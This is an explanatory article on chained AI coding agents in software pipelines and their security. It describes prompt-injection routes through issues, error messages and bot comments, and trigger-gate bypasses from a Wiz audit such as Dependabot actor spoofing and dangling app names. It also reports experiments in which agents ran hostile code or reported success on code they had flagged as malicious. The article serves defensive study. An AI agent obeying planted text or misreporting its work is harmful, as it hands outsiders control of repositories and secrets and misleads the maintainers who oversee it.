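# Chained AI agents in coding pipelines and the security of automated code fixes

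## How one agent's output comes to drive another agent's code edits

In software development, an agent chain is a sequence in which the output of one AI agent starts or instructs the next. Most agents in these chains are coding agents, which are language models with tools for reading and editing a project's files and running commands. A fix agent is a coding agent that repairs a reported fault. A review agent comments on a proposed change or approves it. At first, a person usually passed text from one agent to the next. During 2025 and 2026, several vendors connected the agents directly, so an alert or comment can now lead to code edits before anyone has read it.

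### A running example

This section uses the example of a hypothetical small open-source library that websites use to store files uploaded by visitors. Its code is in a repository, a shared folder that keeps every past version, on the hosting site GitHub. Anyone with an account can open an issue, a public post that reports a bug or asks for something. To change the code, a contributor works on a branch (a separate line of edits), saves the work in steps called commits, and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the branch to the shared code. Each pull request has a page where others can read the differences and comment. Merging a pull request means accepting it.

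The library also has a continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD) pipeline, which automatically tests, builds and releases the code. The pipeline consists of workflows, which are automated jobs started by events in the repository, such as a new commit or comment. Workflows need credentials to do anything useful. An access token works like a login for a program and carries particular permissions, such as reading or writing code. A secret is any credential that the project keeps private for its workflows to use, such as the key for publishing a new release.

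Suppose a scanner raises an alert that a library builds a file path from a visitor-supplied name without checking the name, so a visitor might reach files outside the upload folder. A fix agent picks up the alert, adds a check and opens a pull request. A review agent reads the change and comments that the check misses one way of writing an unsafe name. The fix agent reads the comment and edits the branch again. The tests pass, a person or an automated rule merges the change, and a release workflow publishes a new version. Websites that depend on the library will eventually install that version.

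Products exist for every step in that story. The points to watch are the handoffs, where one program's output becomes a fix agent's input. They differ in what text is passed, which agent can write to the repository, and whether a person has to act.

### From an alert to a fix

GitHub's product for the first step is Agentic Autofix, which the company announced in *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026). Someone assigns an alert to Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant. Copilot explores the relevant files, writes a fix, reruns the analysis to see whether the alert goes away, tries again if needed, and opens a draft pull request. Writing the fix typically takes two to four minutes.

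Little text passes between the agents in this handoff. GitHub's *About autofix for code scanning* describes the input as the alert's description and location. Copilot adds what it finds in the code and any standing instructions from the repository or organisation, then writes its changes to a branch. A person reviews the pull request, can comment on it to ask for further edits, and merges it.

Starting the process takes less human attention than finishing it. A person can assign the alert with a button, or a program can assign it through GitHub's API. GitHub also extended the feature to ordinary code quality findings, and a user can assign up to 25 of them at once (*Remediate Code Quality findings with agentic autofix*, 2026).

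This first handoff doesn't always have to involve two agents. GitHub's own scanner, CodeQL, is a conventional program that matches code against fixed queries. But Agentic Autofix also accepts alerts from other companies' tools. Marcelo Oliveira, a vice president of product management at GitHub, also mentions a new AI scanner among the company's own detection tools in the Help Net Security interview *GitHub Agentic Autofix and the question of who owns a bad AI patch*. When an AI scanner raises the alert, the first link is a language model as well.

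Rerunning CodeQL is a better check than asking a second model, because it doesn't depend on anyone's prose. But GitHub warns that Copilot reruns only the standard queries, so it can't confirm a fix for an alert that came from a custom query or the extended security set, and that fixes for third-party alerts carry no guarantee. On who carries the risk, Oliveira says that GitHub is responsible for the quality of its suggestions, while customers decide what to merge.

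### From an error report to a fix

Suppose nobody scanned the upload library and it crashed on a live website. Sentry collects such errors from running applications, and its agent, Seer, investigates them. According to Sentry's *Autofix* documentation, Seer may examine error messages, stack traces (the list of function calls running when the program failed), logs, performance data and the project's code. It settles on a root cause, then a plan. Seer can then write the code itself or pass the job to an outside coding agent, such as a cloud agent from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor.

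Seer sends Cursor's agent much more text than a GitHub alert provides. *Seer can now trigger Cursor Agents to fix your bugs* (Mueng, 2025) lists stack traces, "breadcrumbs" (the trail of events that led up to the error), the effect on users and Seer's root cause analysis. The agent also gets a working copy of the codebase in which it can run the program, and it returns a pull request. Seer diagnoses the bug, and Cursor's agent writes the fix using its own login and its own access to the repository.

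A user can launch the Cursor agent from a menu beside Seer's analysis. Sentry's *Cursor Agent* page explains that users can also choose Cursor as a project's coding agent in Seer's settings, which lets it launch automatically. Seer starts by itself on an error that has occurred at least 10 times, most recently within the last 14 days, and that a model has scored as fixable enough. These thresholds save money and attention but do little to stop an outsider, since a visitor who can make a website fail once can often make it fail ten times.

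Project owners choose whether the automation stops at the root cause, the plan, or a drafted pull request. Sentry's *Build an automated debugging workflow with Seer* adds the handoff to a coding agent as a further "stopping point", though the coding agent continues the work after Seer stops. An organisation can also forbid Seer to create pull requests. Sentry notes, however, that this setting "does not affect workflows involving your own coding agent", so a team that relies on Cursor apparently has to set that limit elsewhere.

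### From a review comment to a fix

In the upload library example, the fix agent edits its work a second time because a review agent found a gap. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, launched this kind of loop in February 2026. Its *Closing the Agent Loop* (2026) promised that Devin could pick up comments from its own review agent, Devin Review, and from any other bot that comments on a pull request, with no human in the loop for "mechanical" fixes. A person would look at the pull request once the bots had stopped finding problems.

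According to Cognition's *Devin Review* documentation, a Devin session that opened a pull request on GitHub now receives the review findings before they are posted there individually. The session fixes what it can and records a decision on each finding. Devin then posts one review listing the fixes, and posts the findings it left to a person as comments. It does not post the findings it judged invalid, although they remain visible in Devin's own interface. The agent that wrote the code therefore also decides which criticisms of it GitHub readers see.

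Devin can push its repairs straight to the pull request's branch, according to a Cognition setup guide. By default on new accounts, Devin Review examines every push to a pull request that Devin has opened, and Devin fixes what the review finds. Cognition's help pages conflict on whether this requires a setting that admits bot comments. The *Bot comment settings* page still lists the setting as a requirement, while the Devin Review page says it isn't one. If no Devin session is handling a pull request, someone has to click to bring Devin in.

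The final human review is also optional, at least for customers in one beta programme, because Cognition's Autoapprover can approve a pull request without a person. It doesn't merge anything, but many repositories require one approval before a merge, so if the project has switched on automatic merging, Devin's approval may be enough to trigger the merge. GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests, so Cognition tells customers to have Devin open them under a human user's name. Such a pull request lists a person as its author, even though Devin may have both written and approved the change.

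Cursor sells a similar pair. Its review agent, Bugbot, examines each update to a pull request by default. It also reads existing comments so it can build on earlier feedback without repeating it, according to Cursor's *Bugbot* documentation. Bugbot Autofix then starts a separate cloud agent to fix the problems Bugbot found. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Closing the code review loop with Bugbot Autofix* that each of these agents works in its own virtual machine, where it can test the software.

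A setting determines where Bugbot's fixes go. Cursor's *Bugbot Autofix* release note describes two options. Bugbot can post a preview as a comment, which a person merges into the pull request with a short command, or it can push the changes directly to the branch "with no interaction required". Cursor's documentation recommends a third option, in which the agent puts its fixes on a new branch. Even when the agent pushes directly, the edits go into the pull request and not yet into the shared code, so a person can still stop them at the merge. By default, Bugbot's findings produce a neutral status, so unresolved bugs don't block a merge even if the project requires Bugbot's check to run first.

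A project can keep Bugbot's settings in a file in its repository. Bugbot reads that file from the branch that would receive the change, never from the pull request, so someone opening a pull request can't rewrite the rules for its review. The file can reduce what Autofix may do but can't extend it.

### From a failed test to a fix

A handoff can start with a failed test. OpenAI's *Auto-fix CI failures with Codex* describes a workflow for this that any project can copy. When the project's main workflow fails, a second workflow starts. It fetches the failing version of the code, installs OpenAI's coding agent Codex and logs in with a stored secret. Codex gets a fixed instruction to run the tests, find the smallest change that makes them pass, make only that change, and stop. If the tests then pass, the workflow opens a pull request for a person to review.

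That instruction contains no error message. Codex reruns the tests itself and reads the output along with the code. Everything in the failing version therefore reaches Codex, including any text its author put there.

Other vendors involve a person at different points. GitHub's *One-click fixes for failing Actions with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) describes a button on the failed run. When the user clicks it, Copilot pushes a fix to the user's branch and tags the user for review. Google's agent Jules starts without a click. According to Google's *Auto-Fixing CI Failures and configure Jules to commit as you* (2026), Jules receives the error from a failed check on its own pull request, works out a repair and resubmits, and repeats this for as long as checks fail. Cursor's *CI autofix* template either commits a fix or leaves a comment explaining why a human has to take over. Anthropic's *Bringing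 automated preview, review, and merge to Claude Code on desktop* introduced an option to combine automatic fixing with automatic merging in the desktop version of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. With both switched on, a repair may be merged without anyone looking at it.

### Injection, deputies and blast radius

All of these agents share a weakness because a language model receives its task and the material it has to read as one stream of text. Developers can train the model to tell the two apart, which helps, but nothing in the model enforces the distinction. In a prompt injection attack, someone places text where the agent will read it, such as in an issue, a code comment, a file name or an error message, and the agent follows it as an instruction.

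The outsider gains the agent's access. Outsiders can't write to the upload library's repository, but the fix agent can, because the maintainers gave it a token for that purpose. If an outsider's text leads the fix agent to make an edit, GitHub accepts the edit because the token is valid and the action is permitted. In computer security, a trusted program that an untrusted party gets to act on its behalf is called a confused deputy. The term fits here because the outsider doesn't have to bypass any access controls.

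The harm a compromised agent can do depends on its blast radius, which is everything it could read, change or publish with the access it holds. That access is often wider than the task requires. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web* documentation, a cloud session can reach any repository the connecting GitHub account can see, whether or not the owner has installed Claude's GitHub app there. A maintainer who connects a personal account to fix one path check in the upload library may also be exposing an employer's private code. Anthropic advises narrowing the account's access on GitHub itself.

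OpenAI's sample workflow grants its token permission to write to the repository and to pull requests, and it makes the OpenAI key available to the entire job. That job also runs the project's own installation scripts and tests, so faulty or hostile code in the failing version would run with access to the key. A simple fix is to give the key only to the steps that log in and run Codex, and to have a separate job with the write permission open the pull request.

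### Why a chain differs from a single agent

Vendors built these links to spare users the tedious work of copying text between tools. Mueng saw many users copying Seer's analysis into Cursor by hand, Cognition saw them pasting between Devin and a review agent, and Google mentions users who pasted error logs back into Jules. Many probably barely glanced at what they pasted, but they had a chance to notice if a bug report contained something besides a description of a bug.

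Without that person, the origin of a text gets harder to see with each step. In the upload library example, a visitor chose the file name that caused the crash, and that name may well appear in the error message. Seer reads the message and writes an analysis, which the Cursor agent receives as another agent's finding, with a plan to carry out. If the visitor's words have shaped Seer's conclusions, the Cursor agent can't reliably tell which sentences come from the code and which from the visitor, and text that would look suspicious in a raw log can look ordinary in a diagnosis.

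The change of author also matters for access rules. Many systems have a trigger gate, a rule that determines whose comment, issue or commit may start an agent. When people review a pull request that Seer has opened, Sentry has Seer act only on reviews from those with write access to the repository. For a review bot, the stated condition is that its review includes comments on specific lines. Seer therefore ignores a stranger who writes to it directly, but it might act on the stranger's claim if a review bot reads it in a comment and repeats it in a finding, because the gate checks who posted the finding and not what the poster had read.

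Permissions combine along a chain of agents. A review agent that can only read code and post comments is mostly harmless on its own. But once a fix agent acts on those comments, whoever controls the comments has some control over the code. To judge the risk, a maintainer has to consider what the first agent reads together with what the last one can write, rather than checking each agent's settings separately.

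Some handoffs are more dangerous than others. An outsider has little influence over the wording of a CodeQL alert, which comes largely from whoever wrote the query, but has much more over a free-form analysis of user-supplied errors. Even when it starts from an alert, though, Copilot goes on to read the repository, which may also contain text from outsiders. Planted text may also have no effect, because the first agent may drop it when summarising or the second may refuse to follow it. A chain could even be safer than a single agent if its agents checked each other's work, but the second agent would have to examine the original evidence as well as the first agent's account of it.

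### Steering, mistakes and loops

The chain can also go wrong through an ordinary mistake, with no attacker involved. The scanner in the running example might raise a false alarm, or the review agent might object to a correct check, and the fix agent would then damage working code. The handoff also makes this kind of failure worse, because a wrong diagnosis stated confidently arrives in the same format as a right one. Tests catch some of these errors, but an agent told to make the tests pass can do so with a change that is wrong in a way no test covers. If the upload library has no test for odd file names, for example, a broken path check will go through. A narrowly scoped access token limits what an attacker can reach, but it doesn't prevent a bad repair in the files the agent was supposed to edit.

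The third failure is an endless loop. In Cognition's description, a review bot comments on Devin's pull request, Devin responds with a change, the bot comments on that change, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely. This can happen without either program malfunctioning, as long as the review agent can always find something to comment on and the fix agent always responds. Every round costs money and adds edits that someone will eventually have to read. Cognition's general remedy is to have Devin ignore other bots unless an administrator allows them. It also pauses automatic reviews of a pull request when they reach a spending limit. Sentry caps Seer's automatic attempts to repair failed tests.

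Cursor's cap is more specific. In the Cursor forum thread *BugBot AutoFix stopping mid pr*, a user with about 20 findings on a pull request reported that Autofix had stopped partway through. The reply explained that Autofix starts at most three times per pull request in 24 hours when it commits to the existing branch. This limit doesn't apply when Autofix puts fixes on new branches, but people then have more branches and pull requests to sort through.

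## Which agents may trigger others: product documentation and code audits

Cursor's limit of three automatic runs stops a loop already under way. A trigger gate can prevent the loop from starting by rejecting the other bot's request. Most vendors' gates check whether the sender's account has permission to change the project's code and whether a person or a program is using the account.

Every GitHub event has an actor, the account that caused it. An actor can be a person or a GitHub App, which is a program with its own GitHub identity and a username that ends in "[bot]". A project owner who installs an app grants it particular permissions on the repository. But anyone can register an app, and an app that nobody has installed on the upload library can still open an issue there if the repository is public, as any user can. The "[bot]" ending therefore shows only that an account is a program,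 not that the project trusts it.

### Devin's three modes

Devin follows the pull requests it works on and normally responds to new comments automatically. Its documentation describes three modes for handling comments from bots, and an administrator sets the mode for the whole organisation. In the default mode, "No bots", Devin ignores them. In "All bots", Devin treats them exactly like comments from people. In "Selected only", which Cognition recommends for most teams, Devin responds only to bots whose usernames are on a list.

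Cognition says the default is meant to prevent endless loops. It tells teams to add bots one at a time, check how each one interacts with Devin, and return to "No bots" if a loop appears. This is a sensible test for loops but a poor one for security, because a scanner that comments once on each pull request will never cause a loop but may still copy an outsider's words into its comment.

Even in "No bots" mode, Devin always processes a bot's comment about a failed lint check (an automated check for style errors and common mistakes), because Cognition wants it to be able to respond to failed checks. Devin recognises these comments by a fixed phrase in the text, so the exemption applies to any bot that writes that phrase. Comments that pass the bot filter still go through Devin's other checks, such as a monitoring checkbox on the pull request, but Cognition doesn't say whether any of those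 would stop a bot from outside the project.

A team can require people to mention Devin before it responds, which keeps Devin out of ordinary conversation, but approved bots are exempt. If a team uses this setting and has also approved a scanner, developers can discuss a bug in the comments without triggering Devin, but any finding from the scanner can still prompt it to edit the code.

One of Cognition's sample entries for the list is github-actions[bot]. GitHub's workflows post under this account when they use their default credentials, so different workflows can share it. Suppose the upload library has one workflow that reports test results and another that posts AI reviews of strangers' pull requests. Both would normally post as github-actions[bot], so a team that approves the account for the test results also approves it for the AI reviews.

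### Claude Code Action

GitHub Actions is GitHub's system for running workflows, and Claude Code Action is a ready-made step that runs Claude Code in a workflow. People can call Claude by mentioning it in an issue or pull request. A project can also give Claude an instruction to carry out whenever a chosen event occurs.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, the step runs two checks on the actor before Claude starts. On issue and pull request events, the actor must have write access to the repository. On every event, the actor must be a person or a bot that the project has listed in the `allowed_bots` setting. The second check also applies to scheduled runs, which GitHub attributes to an account, usually that of whoever last changed the schedule. A nightly job will therefore fail if a bot made that change and isn't on the list.

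Anthropic, like Cognition, explains its check on bots as a way to prevent loops.

Another setting, `allowed_non_write_users`, loosens the first check. It takes a list of usernames, or an asterisk to admit everyone. A project might use this so that Claude can label new bug reports, many of which come from strangers. Anthropic's *Security* guide marks the setting as risky and recommends it only for workflows with extremely limited permissions, such as those that can only edit issues.

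The setting takes effect only if the project itself supplies Claude's token. Anthropic recommends the workflow's automatic token, which expires when the job ends. It advises against a personal access token, a developer's long-lived credential, because an attacker might recover it piece by piece over many runs. When the setting is on, Claude Code also tries to remove secrets from the environment of any program it starts, though Anthropic says this reduces but does not eliminate the risk of prompt injection.

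The lower-level component, `claude-code-base-action`, has none of these checks. It runs Claude for any actor whose event starts the workflow, so a project that uses it has to write its own checks.

### OpenAI's codex-action

OpenAI's equivalent, codex-action, also admits only users with write access by default. A project can use `allow-users` to add people by username or, with an asterisk, to admit everyone. OpenAI's *Security* guide warns that strangers may then file unrelated issues to get free work out of Codex at the project's expense.

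The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* had a single switch for bots, `allow-bots`. It was off by default, and turning it on let any app or bot skip the write-access check. In the September 2026 version, the switch applies only to github-actions[bot], and projects can allow other bots by listing their usernames in `allow-bot-users`. The list doesn't accept an asterisk as a wildcard, so a project can no longer let in every bot at once.

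### GitHub's brake on chained workflows

GitHub has its own restriction beneath the vendors' controls. It gives each workflow run a temporary token, GITHUB_TOKEN. According to GitHub's *Triggering a workflow*, most events that a workflow causes with this token don't start further workflows. If a workflow in the upload library uses the token to push a commit, the workflow that normally tests every push doesn't run. Labeling an issue with the token likewise doesn't start workflows that respond to labels. The restriction is meant to prevent workflows from accidentally triggering each other in a loop.

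The rule has two exceptions. Dispatch events, which are explicit requests to run a workflow, always start the run. And when a workflow uses the default token to open, update or reopen a pull request, GitHub prepares the usual test runs but holds them until someone with write access approves them.

GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026) announced the second exception in June 2026. Until then, bot-created pull requests started no workflows, so a team could accidentally merge one untested. GitHub requires a person to approve the workflows because they may have access to sensitive information, and generated code shouldn't run there automatically. For Enterprise Server, the edition that companies host themselves, GitHub lists only the dispatch exception.

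GitHub is similarly cautious with its own agent, Copilot. It treats Copilot like an outside contributor, so workflows on Copilot's pull requests wait for a person to approve them. Because this wait slows down teams that want to know whether Copilot's work passes the tests, GitHub let administrators remove it (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026).

The default token's restrictions get in the way of teams that want a chain to run unattended. Suppose the upload library's maintainers want a fix agent to push a repair, the tests to run, and a failed test to start the agent again. With the default token, the tests either don't start or wait for someone to approve them. GitHub documents an alternative, which is to use a GitHub App's token or a personal access token. Events created with either start workflows as usual, and pull request runs no longer need approval.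 The chain can then run unattended, but nobody has to look at the agent's code before it runs in the pipeline. GitHub also no longer stops the chain from looping, so the maintainers would need to add their own cap on the number of rounds.

The replacement credential may also let a compromised workflow do more damage. According to *GitHub Removes PAT Requirement for Agentic Workflows*, a compromised workflow is a much bigger problem with a broad personal access token than with the default token, which is short-lived and has only the permissions in the workflow file. As the title indicates, GitHub no longer requires a personal token for its own agentic workflows. An app's token can be a reasonable middle option if the owner gives the app few permissions and access to only one repository.

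GitHub's rule restricts workflows but not outside services. Devin runs on Cognition's servers and receives new comments through webhooks, which are notices GitHub sends to outside systems. A comment posted with the default token can't start a Claude Code Action workflow, but it can reach Devin if the team has approved github-actions[bot]. A team that relies on GitHub's rule therefore has to know where each of its agents runs.

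In July 2026, GitHub also began holding workflow runs it identifies as potentially malicious until someone with write access approves them, according to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026). The hold needs no configuration but applies only to public repositories on GitHub.com.

### Wiz's audit of the gates

In *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, the cloud security company Wiz checked whether the gates' code did what the vendors intended. The audit covered Claude Code Action, codex-action, Google's run-gemini-cli and GitHub's ai-inference, among others. The researchers assumed that an attacker who controls an agent's input will eventually succeed with a prompt injection, so they looked at who could supply the input and how much damage could follow.

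Only Claude Code Action and codex-action had a built-in permission check. The others left the check to the workflow's author. Workflows that respond to strangers' issues and comments have access to the project's secrets. If the upload library's maintainers add Google's step to such a workflow without writing their own rule, nothing checks who triggers the agent. Wiz recommends adding a condition that accepts comments only from the project's owners, members and collaborators.

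The two built-in checks shared a flaw. They looked up a person's access to the repository but approved any account whose name ended in "[bot]" without a lookup. In codex-action, this happened only if the project had switched on `allow-bots`. In Claude Code Action, the write-access check always approved bots, and the project relied on a separate check that required a human actor to reject them.

The programmers had apparently treated every bot as if the project's owner had installed it. An outsider's app could therefore pass the access check of any public project that allowed all bots, even if the app was not installed on that project's repository. The fix is to check whether the specific app has permission to act on the repository.

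A project that lists its bots by name avoids this problem, but an outsider may be able to gain its trust by registering an app under a listed name. GitHub doesn't let two apps share a name, but a listed name may be free because someone misspelled it or the original app no longer exists. Wiz calls such cases "dangling GitHub Apps", after the lapsed web domains that other sites still point to. Checking the app's permanent ID number would be safer, because a new app can't claim another app's ID.

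The flaw involving Dependabot works even though the name belongs to the right bot. Dependabot is GitHub's service for updating the outside packages that a project uses, and Wiz found several workflows in popular projects that allowed it to start Claude. The gate checks GitHub's actor field. Synacktiv's *GitHub Actions exploitation* explains that this field names the last account to act on a pull request, which isn't necessarily the account that wrote it. Dependabot accepts certain requests in comments, and an outsider can get it to act on the outsider's own pull request. The actor field then names Dependabot. In Wiz's logs, one run fails under a researcher's account and the next passes under Dependabot's.

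Here Dependabot is a confused deputy. The flaw is older than AI agents, and Boost Security's *Confused Deputy Auto-Merge* describes it in ordinary workflows that merge Dependabot's updates automatically. It has also caused damage. Boost Security's *Weaponizing Dependabot* reports that attackers used the pattern against the Kong Ingress Controller project in December 2024. For pull requests, a safer gate would also check where the code came from. Dependabot's genuine updates are on a branch in the project's own repository, while an outsider's change usually comes from a fork, a copy of the repository under another account.

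### What the vendors changed, and how many projects were exposed

OpenAI responded to the audit by adding the `allow-bot-users` list and removing Dependabot from the accounts trusted under `allow-bots`. Anthropic changed its *Security* guide, which in November 2025 described `allowed_bots` only as a way to enable specific bots or all of them. By June 2026, Anthropic was warning in the guide that an allowed bot needs neither write access nor an installation on the repository. It also warned that if `allowed_bots` is set to `*`, any app on a public repository may be able to start Claude with its own prompt.

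OpenAI's fix protects more people because it doesn't depend on anyone reading a warning. A maintainer who copied a Claude workflow with an asterisk in its list of allowed bots in 2025 still lets any bot trigger it. But both products still identify allowed bots by name, so maintainers should check that each name belongs to an existing app they trust.

*Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) reports that Claude Code Action didn't apply its human-actor check to runs with a standing instruction until January 2026. For part of the period, then, Wiz was too optimistic in presenting its bypasses as a danger only for projects that had loosened the default settings.

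The audit is good evidence of what was possible and what the defaults were, but much weaker evidence of how many projects loosened those defaults. Wiz counted more than 12,000 public workflows that use Claude Code Action and more than 1,000 that use Google's step, but these figures include projects with safe settings. Wiz also found misconfigured workflows in repositories with a combined total of over 200,000 stars, which are bookmarks users give to projects they like. A few famous projects could account for that whole total. These counts exclude private repositories, where much commercial software is written. Attackers did exploit a similar misconfiguration at Cline, an open-source coding agent, in February 2026, according to RyotaK.

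Wiz also tested what an agent might reveal if an attacker got past the gate. Models are generally very cautious about the secrets that GitHub passes to a workflow. But the steps that log a workflow in to Google's, Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud often save the credentials in an ordinary file, which a model may not recognise as sensitive. In one test, Wiz opened an issue with a routine-looking request that covered such a file. Gemini refused to post the result as a new issue but printed it in the workflow's log.

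Claude did recognise the secrets in a similar test, but only after reading the file. The project had turned on detailed logging, so the secrets were already in the log. Wiz advises projects to keep cloud logins out of workflows that give an agent wide access, and to avoid detailed logs in public repositories. Anthropic leaves detailed logging off by default, but enabling GitHub's debug mode turns it on automatically.

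### Trusted senders and untrusted text

Even a gate that identified every sender correctly would have the same weakness as Seer's, because a trusted bot can repeat a stranger's words. For example, when someone opens a pull request, OpenAI's sample review workflow gives Codex the title and description, then posts Codex's answer as a comment from github-actions[bot], the account in Cognition's sample list for Devin. A stranger's text in the description can therefore influence Codex's review and reach Devin in a comment from an approved bot.

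People can pass on hostile text in the same way. OpenAI describes a project where a maintainer approves a run by labeling an outsider's issue. The run passes the permission check because the maintainer has write access, but the outsider wrote the issue. The maintainer may not have seen all of it, since GitHub's web page hides HTML comments that a model receives in full. OpenAI also lists commit messages, screenshots, and instruction files included in a pull request as possible sources of hostile text. The OpenAI developer guide generally advises cleaning such text before giving it to Codex and limiting who can start the workflow.

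Jha's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes a flaw that let a collaborator who wasn't allowed to start Claude add text to a run that a maintainer had already authorised.

Claude Code Action automatically removes HTML comments, invisible characters and several other means of hiding instructions before the text reaches Claude, though Anthropic expects attackers to find new ones. It doesn't remove visible instructions. A project can also use `include_comments_by_actor` to choose whose comments reach Claude. This blocks a stranger's own comments, but if an allowed review bot quotes the stranger, the quotation reaches Claude in the bot's comment.

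## Experiments on hostile instructions passed from agent to agent

When a review bot quotes a stranger, the stranger's text gets past the trigger gate, but it does no harm unless the next agent acts on it. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) introduced the idea of hostile instructions that copy themselves from one language model to the next, like a computer virus. Later experiments measured how often text planted in one agent's input changes what another agent does.

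### An error message becomes a task

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, tested AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems. In most of the set-ups, an orchestrator (an agent that decides which agent works next) directed others that could read files, browse the web, write code or run it. The user made a harmless request, such as asking what a file or web page contained. The attacker controlled that file or page and had disguised its contents as an error message claiming that the only way to view the material was to run it.

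The file-reading agent passed this message on as the result of its work. The orchestrator treated the message as a failed task with a suggested remedy and told the code-running agent to carry out the remedy. The file reader was a confused deputy, because it turned an outsider's request into a report from a trusted agent. An orchestrator can't ignore all such reports, since it also needs them to recover from ordinary failures.

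An attack counted as successful if the system ran the hostile program, which the researchers had replaced with a harmless marker. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, but Crew AI worked only with the two GPT models. The paper reports average success rates of 45–64% for attacks in which a web page led the system to download a hostile file. However, its model-by-model results for AutoGen average 67–77%, so the researchers seem to have swapped the averages for web pages and local files. Success rates for individual combinations of model and framework ranged from 2% to 100%.

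The individual models' caution didn't protect the system. GPT-4o never ran this kind of program when a user asked for it outright, but systems built on GPT-4o ran it in 58–90% of trials with the hostile web page. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings beside it, but still reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered the agent to run the code.

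Triedman and colleagues compared new injection wording with older wording, which almost never worked on the same multi-agent systems. The comparison shows that the new wording is more effective, but it doesn't show that adding agents increases the risk, because they didn't test a single agent with all the same tools. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) does compare single agents with multi-agent systems. It reports that orchestration increased the risk and reversed some of the patterns seen with single agents, where GPT-4o had looked cautious. But the researchers also adapted the attack text for the multi-agent systems, so the number of agents wasn't the only difference between the tests.

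### The same words from a more trusted source

In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), every model tested ran a malicious command when another agent asked it to, without injection. The paper suggests that models apply different rules to other agents than to people. The test starts with an agent already making a harmful request, so it can't show how often hostile text would lead an agent to make one. The result does suggest that an agent could be more likely to act on a visitor's words once a diagnosing agent has restated them.

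*They'll Verify. They Just Won't Act* (2026) examines a similar effect in a coding pipeline with five agents, running on five models from three providers. The hostile text enters through an issue, and the attack succeeds if the deployed code sends a fake secret to the attacker's address. The study began with a technology chief's belief that if one agent is compromised, "the others will verify." The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and found that the decisive factor was authority framing, which means presenting a request as if it came from someone entitled to make it. Leaked system prompts mattered less, and the agents showed no strong tendency to leave the checking to each other.

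Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, isolated the effect of presentation by changing only where a coding agent read the same hostile text. The agent had to fix a failing test in a small to-do-list application. The attacker controlled the backend, a separate service that the test called. The text appeared in a debugging document, in a log, or in the error that the backend returned when the agent ran the test. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the hostile action, such as sending a fake key to the researchers' server.

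| Where the agent met the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Document | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| Log | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| Error returned by the backend | 93.3% | 97.8% |

The agent read the text in every trial, so the difference comes from what it thought the text was. The backend was an ordinary program, not an AI agent, but a fix agent that starts from a failed test relies on the same kind of message.

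Fu and colleagues also built a longer chain, in which each agent carried out the hostile action and copied the instruction into a new test file. Another agent, with no memory of the earlier ones, then ran that file. The instruction survived all five steps with each of three models. The researchers present this as proof that such spread is possible, not as an estimate of how likely it is at each step.

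### What a handoff leaves out

An agent that receives a summary sees only what the summariser kept. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) uses the term "provenance loss" for a rewrite that removes where a text came from. The rewrite may leave the claim unchanged, but a later agent can no longer tell whether it was a user's instruction, a model's guess or a line from a web page.

When a long session fills a coding agent's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, the agent writes a summary and continues from that. Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, examined nine open-source coding agents. Five of them (pi, opencode, Cline, Aider and OpenHands) turn the conversation into one long text before summarising it, with a written label showing who sent each message. They don't neutralise imitation labels inside files or web pages, so a planted line can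 enter the summary as something the user said.

This happened in 87–100% of trials with those five agents. It never happened with Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code or Continue, which store the sender in a separate field that the message's text can't alter. The flaw is in ordinary code, and the five agents' developers can fix it by neutralising the imitation labels or by storing the sender separately. Dabirsiaghi, who works at the security company Pixee, mostly tested the summarising components rather than whole products. In the one product he ran in full, pi, the agent went on to run the attacker's command about half the time with the planted line present and never without it.

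A summary can lose the warning that a claim is unverified, even without an attacker. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, gave models a claim, marked as unverified, that an action was authorised. Summarisers lost the meaning of the mark in 10–13% of outputs, and models that compressed notes for storage lost it in 36–90%. Hu then built a chain in which one model summarised the claim, another compressed it, and a third decided whether to allow the action. The deciding models approved 0–5% of risky actions when the mark was in place, but 57–81% after the claim had passed through the chain.

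A better summariser kept the wording 98% of the time, yet the deciding models still approved 43–48% of the risky actions, so the missing mark wasn't the only cause. Hu's chain used small models with at most 14 billion parameters, so the rates may not carry over to products. But the same thing could happen to an honest mistake in the upload library if a scanner's "possible problem" reaches the fix agent as "problem".

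Tests that measure only immediate harm can miss the danger of outside text becoming more authoritative when a model rewrites it into memory. In one experiment in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026), a small model rewrote outside text into a more authoritative form in 99% of cases, but the attack succeeded immediately in only 8.3%. Any agent that later reads that memory starts from the more authoritative version.

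In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) attacked six agents that processed financial documents. They ran the tests on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, and reported the highest rate among the three. Hostile text in messages between agents made an agent overstep its role in 31% of attempts, compared with 43% for text from outside tools. Signing each message and attaching a list of everyone who had contributed to it cut the 31% to 2.8%. A signature alone can't help when a genuine agent repeats hostile text, because the signature is still valid, but the list can help if it names outside sources as well as agents. The figures need some caution because the paper's overall rate of 4.2% with all defences combined doesn't match its results by category, which average about 3.2%.

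### Multiplying the pass rates

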